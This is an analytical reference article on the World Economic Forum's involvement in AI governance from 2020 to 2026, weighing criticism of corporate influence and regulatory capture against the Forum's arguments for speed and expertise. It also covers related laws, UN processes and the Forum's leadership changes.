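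The Council's members contributed to the World Economic Forum's *The AI Governance Journey*, which describes the growth of the field, identifies best practices and makes non-binding recommendations to governments and executives.

The Forum launched the Global AI Action Alliance in January 2021 to turn ethical principles into tools that organisations would use. IT-Online reported that it had over 100 members, including companies, governments, international organisations, non-profits and academics. Its steering committee was broader than the Council's leadership. According to VentureBeat, it included IBM chief executive Arvind Krishna, the OECD, UNESCO and Sharan Burrow, general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation. Burrow's inclusion was an improvement on the Forum's own board of trustees, which had no union leader.

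Corporate fees pay for most of the Forum's work, but here a charity, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, gave $500,000. According to Cheney (2021), in *New alliance aims to draw unheard voices into ethical AI conversation*, the foundation's president, Vilas Dhar, thought that AI technologies were "in too few hands to shape our common future". The Forum's critics believe something very similar. But Dhar told VentureBeat that the foundation gave priority to "shared decision making, rather than corralling the behavior of tech companies", although someone who thinks that a few companies have too much control over AI might well want to restrain them.

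### Guidelines for buying AI

One of the Centre's first AI frameworks was a set of guidelines for public bodies that buy AI systems. Government officials working with the Forum produced it, and VentureBeat described it as one of the first known guides to the risks of buying AI from private suppliers. The British government's Office for AI worked with the Centre on the guidelines, and in June 2020 the government published a version for its own public sector.

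Under the British guidelines, buyers should assemble a team with a mix of skills, assess the data the system will need, and weigh the likely benefits against the risks before they sign a contract. At this stage, they should also describe the problem they want to solve instead of specifying a product, and be wary of systems whose workings nobody can inspect or that lock them in to one supplier. The guidelines also cover continued testing and maintenance after the purchase.

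The guidelines became official because the government published them. Parliament did not have to vote on them, since they advise civil servants on how to spend money under existing procurement law. Governments routinely issue advice to their own staff, and ministers still answer to Parliament for it, which weakens any criticism that the Forum bypassed the legislature.

Such guidance can have more force than its voluntary status suggests. Körber-Stiftung's *Policy recommendations for the governance of Artificial Intelligence* calls procurement "a powerful lever" because governments buy so much, and notes that Canada and others have used procurement rules to govern AI since 2019. A government is free to ignore the Forum's framework, but once it adopts the framework, a supplier that doesn't answer the government's questions may lose the contract.

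This also makes it important to know whose interests the questions serve, because the Centre involves companies in the drafting. Companies that sell AI have an interest in guidance that makes governments more confident about buying it. But the guidelines also contain warnings about opaque systems and lock-in, which a dominant supplier would be unlikely to ask for. Nothing in the guidelines suggests that companies removed or weakened a safeguard officials wanted, which would be capture in the strong sense.

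### From business power to business authority

Some critics focused less on particular frameworks than on what agile governance does for large technology companies. Bot Populi's podcast *The Davos Diaries* examines how such companies influence global governance through the Forum and similar places. In its second episode, Chee Yoke Ling, a Malaysian lawyer who directs the research and advocacy group Third World Network, discusses "Big Tech" and the Forum's idea of agile governance. Renata Avila, a human rights lawyer from Guatemala, discusses the companies' growing influence on governance decisions and civil society's failed strategies on digital issues. Roberto Bissio of Social Watch, a citizens' network, adds that the UN's own inaction left room for corporate capture, a point that partly supports the Forum.

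Calmettes and Pfister offer the most developed version of this criticism. They ask why governments would treat for-profit companies as legitimate leaders in serving the public. Money and expertise give companies power, but authority also requires others to accept that power as rightful.

Their answer draws on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who called any resource that gives people power in a particular setting "capital". Capital can be economic (money), social (connections) or cultural (knowledge and prestige). Calmettes and Pfister add technological capital, such as control of datasets and computing infrastructure. Any of these becomes "symbolic capital" when others stop seeing it as a source of power and take it for competence. In their account, the Forum helps companies make this conversion. It has used its own prestige to spread two ways of talking about the world, multistakeholderism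 and the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

Some critics argue that Schwab treats three claims about the technology as certain: it will inevitably spread, it will inevitably disrupt the world, and governance must adapt by giving technology's leaders a central role. Each claim rules out an alternative. If people chose the direction of technology, for example, governments could regulate those who now choose it, and disruption might be a reason for stronger regulation instead of more partnership.

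Calmettes and Pfister use an interpretive method, reading texts for the meanings they give to events and not testing a hypothesis statistically. Their material includes reports by the Forum, its partners and international organisations, along with meeting agendas and government papers. They note that Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, chose Davos in 1999 to announce the Global Compact, a UN initiative for business that now has more than 24,000 participants. They show that governments and the World Bank use the Forum's competitiveness rankings. The phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" appears in a 2018 declaration by the BRICS countries, a World Trade Organization report and Guterres's *Our Common Agenda*.

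This is good evidence that the Forum's vocabulary spread to people with real authority, but much weaker evidence that it changed what they did. The BRICS governments, for instance, may have liked the phrase because it suited industrial plans they already had. The study does not examine any AI framework, trace any policy from a Forum document to a law, or compare its examples with cases in which governments ignored the Forum. Calmettes and Pfister acknowledge some of these limits, writing that Schwab's legacy in later UN initiatives "is not made explicit" and that the high-tech displays at Davos may have earned the Forum only prestige.

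One of their inferences looks doubtful. They argue that the legitimacy of multistakeholderism must contribute to the Global Compact's success, because neither fair procedures nor strong results can explain that success. A simpler explanation is that joining requires little of companies and improves their image.

### The Forum's case

The World Economic Forum's main argument is speed, and the best version of that argument relies on the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but difficult and expensive to change by the time the harm is clear. The Forum gives the example of ride-sharing and short-term letting platforms. By the time many cities objected that these platforms were breaking existing rules, large numbers of people relied on them for travel or income and had become powerful allies of the companies. This is a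 strong case for acting early but a weaker one for acting gently, because the cities already had rules and were slow to enforce them.

The Forum's argument from expertise is harder to dismiss. Private companies run some of the most powerful technological systems and hold some of the largest datasets, and few regulators can match their specialists. The Forum concluded that corporate policies are themselves a form of governance. It listed Facebook's data policy, which then covered almost 2.4 billion users, alongside the World Trade Organization as an example of global rule-making. This description is reasonable, since Facebook's choices probably affected more people than most national privacy laws. Critics would reply that calling both governance makes it easier to forget that only the World Trade Organization answers to governments. Forum staff have acknowledged the difficulty. Mergenthale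 and colleagues wrote that technology companies "do not have a political mandate" and that governments must find ways of working with them that society accepts as legitimate.

Governments can also reject the Forum's proposals. The Forum's definition of global governance includes no authority that could overrule individual nations, and neither Rwanda nor Britain had to take part in a pilot. This is a good answer to the charge that the Forum imposes its policies, but the freedom to refuse is less useful to a government that lacks the specialists to write an alternative. The Forum itself observed in 2019 that most efforts to govern new technology were ignoring the Global South, where governments are likely to find a ready-made framework most tempting.

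Governments can draw on outside expertise without adopting the Forum's model. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) agree that regulators generally lack the knowledge and resources to manage alone, and they welcome help from companies and academics. But they think it makes "a huge difference" whether countries coordinate AI policy through ad hoc, voluntary arrangements or through robust national and international institutions. They propose an intergovernmental organisation for AI, either new or adapted from an existing one, in which industry and academic experts would support policymakers.

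## The AI Governance Alliance and the dispute over voluntary frameworks (2023–2026)

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forum held a summit in San Francisco on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It published the results as the Presidio Recommendations, 30 proposals for developing such systems responsibly, and in June it launched the AI Governance Alliance to continue the work. The UN, the OECD and the G7 had already proposed their own principles. Jurgens, who ran the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, called such efforts promising in *We must come together to ensure an AI future* but wrote that "alone they are not enough". He thought "global public-private collaboration" was missing.

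Each of the Alliance's three workstreams released a paper at Davos in January 2024, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Calls for Inclusive Access to Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Safe Systems and Technologies produced the Presidio AI Framework, which describes how the companies that build and use a model should share responsibility for its risks. Responsible Applications and Transformation advised organisations adopting generative AI. Resilient Governance and Regulation compared national approaches and argued for international coordination.

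IBM and Accenture, which both sell AI services and advice, worked on the papers as "knowledge partners", the Forum's name for firms that contribute expertise to its publications. Ministers from the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda endorsed the Alliance, and Rwanda's Paula Ingabire said her country had joined so that it and its region would not have to "play catch up". A small country may well have more say in the Alliance than it would by waiting for the United States or the European Union to decide.

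### From governance to adoption

The Alliance has since dropped "Governance" from its name and is now the AI Global Alliance. It has 603 members from more than 500 organisations, according to the World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance*. The Forum's *Initiatives* page describes the Alliance's seven current workstreams: five on adoption, energy or competitiveness, one on AI agents and other advanced systems, and one on governance and regulation. None of the seven reports that the Alliance lists for the first half of 2026 has "governance" or "regulation" in its title.

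The Alliance is part of the Centre for AI Excellence. The World Economic Forum's former Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution is now its Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation, which handles robotics, biotechnology, space and quantum technology. The network of affiliated national centres still uses the old name and added AI centres in London, Paris and Abu Dhabi in January 2026, according to the Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026).

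The network's work can go beyond voluntary guidance and lead to new law, although the example from Serbia did not concern AI. The World Economic Forum says the affiliated centre there led a reform of sick leave "end to end", coordinating a new law, its bylaws and the software, and consulting more than 500 people and organisations on the text.

The AI Governance Alliance spends most of its effort helping companies adopt AI, so it is probably not taking over AI governance. But its interest in adoption going ahead makes it awkward for the alliance to advise governments on when to restrain adoption.

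### Who wrote the 2024 report

The Alliance's fullest advice to governments is *Governance in the Age of Generative AI*, a white paper the World Economic Forum published in October 2024. Of the 11 people credited with writing it or contributing as staff, nine worked for Accenture, including two of the three lead authors, and two worked for the Forum. The nine from Accenture included its chief corporate and government affairs officer and a manager in government relations.

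The paper names 106 members of the working group that commented on the drafts. The count by employer below is this reference's own.

| Employer | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and a trade association | 48 | 45% |
| Governments and intergovernmental bodies | 20 | 19% |
| Universities and research institutes | 20 | 19% |
| Non-profits, think tanks and similar bodies | 18 | 17% |

Some of these placements are debatable. The first row includes a law firm, for example, and the last includes two centres from the Forum's own network. Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Tencent all had someone in the group, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not. About 20 of the 48 in the first row had jobs in public policy, government relations or corporate affairs, so influencing governments was part of their work. The list has no trade union, and only one member, from Rwanda, worked for an organisation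 based in Africa.

The group included some skeptics, such as the Center for Humane Technology, the Mozilla Foundation and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry. But Accenture and the Forum wrote the drafts, and these members commented on them.

### What the report asks for

The paper's recommendations are not binding. A disclaimer separates its findings from the views of the Forum and its members, and a note in the acknowledgements separates them from the views of participants. Microsoft and Google, which helped with the recommendations, have therefore not agreed to follow them.

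Most of the recommendations are for governments. Before writing new AI laws or creating an AI agency, they should work out what existing privacy, copyright, consumer protection and competition laws cover. They should settle who is responsible when several firms build on one model, and check that existing regulators have the capacity to enforce the rules. They should also train and hire specialists, watch for new capabilities, and design regulations that can be adjusted in response to their effects.

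Most of the paper's proposals for companies are inducements. It suggests tax incentives, grants and subsidies for responsible practice, preference in public procurement, and access to public datasets. It also proposes "safe harbour" provisions for firms that hesitate to share their models for fear of legal liability. However, it also suggests that governments consider requiring organisations to spend a fixed share of their research budgets on responsible AI.

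The drafters do support some regulation. They accept that market-driven objectives "may not always align with public interest outcomes". They want governments to set standards for entering the market and to require companies to be able to trace a model's outputs to their origins, with allowances for trade secrets and privacy. They also call for treaties "or other norm-building mechanisms" to prohibit certain kinds of generative AI research and use, but do not specify which.

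The World Economic Forum was more careful about agile governance than it had been in 2018. It warned that agility should not weaken oversight, the separation of powers or human rights, and advised governments against copying the technology industry's habit of releasing products first and fixing them later.

### Firms that write their own standards

Gleckman's 2023 complaint about companies governing AI almost without states does not fully apply to the Alliance, because governments are members. A narrower version of the complaint is that firms that build AI or sell advice about it are helping to write the standards by which regulators and customers will judge them.

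The standards are voluntary, but like the Forum's procurement guidelines, they can gain force once a government adopts them. The 2024 paper advises governments to assess existing frameworks and encourage industry to adopt them. Its two examples are a framework from the US standards agency NIST and the Forum's Presidio AI Framework. A government that took this advice could end up judging companies by a document that IBM helped prepare.

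The 2024 paper's passages on responsibility show little sign that companies bent it in their favour. These passages are a likely place to find such bias, since a developer gains when liability falls on the businesses that use its model. The paper tells governments to weigh each firm's control, influence and resources, which points towards holding developers responsible. It also warns that reliance on a few models concentrates power and creates single points of failure. On copyright, it gives both the creators' case for payment and the developers' case against it.

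Any bias toward companies is more likely to be in the order of the steps, which puts existing law and incentives before new obligations. That order suits companies, but many independent lawyers would also advise a government to review its existing laws before passing more, so it does not establish capture in the strong sense. Accenture's interests also differ from a developer's, because it sells advice on responsible AI and may profit from complicated rules.

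Critics can make a stronger case using the paper's own standards. The World Economic Forum says that civil society groups are often few in number, have limited influence on decisions and join the process late, and it acknowledges public concern about regulatory capture. Its proposed remedies for governments include parity between sectors in discussions and disclosure of industry's part in research collaborations. The working group would fail a parity test, with 48 people from the corporate side and 18 from non-profits and similar bodies, but it would pass on disclosure because its membership is public.

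A list of names doesn't show whether the non-profits changed anything, but the Partnership on AI, a comparable body, gives some idea of what can happen. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and it brings companies, academics and campaigners together to write guidance. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020. Access Now still supported dialogue with companies, but it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. This is one former member's judgment, and other campaign groups stayed, presumably because they thought the access was worth having.

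### The Forum's replies

The Forum's main defence is still that regulators cannot keep up. In the 2024 paper, it wrote that regulators "cannot independently ensure the resilient governance" of such a varied and fast-changing technology. Its *Centre for AI Excellence* page describes AI as "outpacing institutions". The European Union's AI Act supports this argument. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models late in the process.

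Multistakeholder groups can work quickly, but the Alliance's record does not show that they are faster than a legislature that has decided to act. The Alliance published its advisory paper 16 months after its launch and two months after the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. California's legislature took about nine months in 2025 to pass SB 53, a binding law on the most advanced AI models, although it could build on a failed attempt from the year before.

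The argument also loses strength if governments follow the paper's advice to recruit AI specialists and train their staff, because a regulator with its own experts would depend less on the companies' experts. The paper also notes that government decisions can be slow "by design" because of the separation of powers.

Another reply is that no single sector can govern AI. Hardly anyone disputes this, but governments can consult every sector and still make the decisions themselves, as Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed.

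The Forum sometimes seems to claim only an advisory role. The paper's foreword calls the Alliance a "sounding board for policy-makers", and most of Gleckman's objections to multistakeholder governance would not apply to consultation. But a sounding board usually responds to someone else's proposals, and here Accenture and the Forum wrote the proposals and officials commented on them.

The Forum also replies that its Alliance has united industry and government with civil society and academia. The working group's membership supports this as a statement about who took part, since it included officials from Brazil, Canada, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and Switzerland, alongside people from the UN and UNICEF. The reply is weaker on whether these groups were balanced, and the Forum's current figures do little to strengthen it. The Forum counts more than 200 business partners, more than 20 governments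 and more than 70 innovators and start-ups at its AI centre, but gives no figure for civil society.

### Laws, the UN and the summits

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, is legally binding, unlike the Forum's frameworks. It requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

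Companies still help write standards under both laws. SB 53 requires each developer to write its own framework and describe how it draws on national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". California can enforce the promises in these frameworks, but the firms decide much of what they promise. Voluntary guidance can prepare the way for law, despite the fear that it only displaces law, but whoever shapes an industry consensus may then also be shaping legal duties.

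State laws also have limited reach, since countries such as Rwanda and Brazil had no vote in California's legislature. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts, and scheduled meetings of the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Companies and campaigners can take part, but governments set the mandate by a process in which every member state has a vote, which answers Gleckman's complaint about who authorised the exercise. Unlike state laws, the UN process does not produce binding rules, because the Dialogue is for discussion and the panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive".

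Government-led AI summits have had some of the same problems as the Forum. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and later ones took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Before the first summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter calling it a "missed opportunity". They complained that the event was closed and gave too much influence to a few technology companies and too little to the workers and communities that AI would affect. The promises that 16 companies made at Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks were also voluntary.

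Putting governments in charge therefore does not guarantee civil society a hearing, but it does let voters hold someone accountable. British voters could remove the ministers who drew up the Bletchley guest list. They voted that government out in July 2024, though for reasons that had little to do with AI.

### Who holds the Forum to account

No electorate can do this to the Forum, which has had to replace most of its leadership since 2025. Devex's *Davos post-Schwab* (2026) recounts that Klaus Schwab resigned in April 2025 after whistleblower allegations and an internal investigation. The Forum later cleared him of material wrongdoing, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *Christine Lagarde elected as next World Economic Forum chair* (2026).

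Two trustees, Larry Fink and André Hoffmann, took over as interim co-chairs in August 2025. Fink is chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, and Hoffmann is vice-chairman of the drug company Roche. In *Statement from Larry Fink and André Hoffmann* (2025), they promised a platform that "turns dialogue into action". Fink's position is more relevant to AI because BlackRock's funds own large stakes in most of the listed companies that develop it, and in 2024 the firm joined Microsoft in a partnership to finance data centres. This is a clear conflict of interest for the co-chair of a foundation that advises governments on regulating AI, though there is no evidence that Fink has altered any of the foundation's frameworks.

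Børge Brende, the Forum president who had signed the 2019 agreement with the UN, resigned in February 2026. US Justice Department documents had shown that he had three business dinners with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and exchanged emails and text messages with him, according to CTV News' *World Economic Forum CEO quits after Epstein ties revealed*. The Forum had opened an independent investigation a few weeks before he resigned. Brende did not mention Epstein in his resignation statement. In *Press Statement from Co-Chairs André Hoffmann and Larry Fink*, Hoffmann and Fink (2026) thanked him for his "significant contributions" and named Alois Zwinggi interim president and chief executive.

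These events are relevant because the Forum and its trustees handled the allegations and chose the new leaders themselves. They do not show whether the Forum's AI guidance is right or wrong. Swiss authorities supervise foundations, but mainly to check that they use their assets for their stated purposes. Although many campaign groups choose their leaders in much the same way, the objection carries more weight against the Forum because it seeks a role in global governance.

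The trustees have shown some independence from the co-chairs. The 28 trustees rejected Fink and Hoffmann's June 2026 proposal for a smaller board, which would have concentrated power, according to Bilanz's *Wie gehts weiter an der WEF-Spitze?* (2026). On 4 December the board voted unanimously to offer the chair to Christine Lagarde, the outgoing president of the European Central Bank, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026). Lagarde plans to accept if the bank's ethics committee agrees, and would start in the second half of March 2027. Fink and Hoffmann remain in charge until then.
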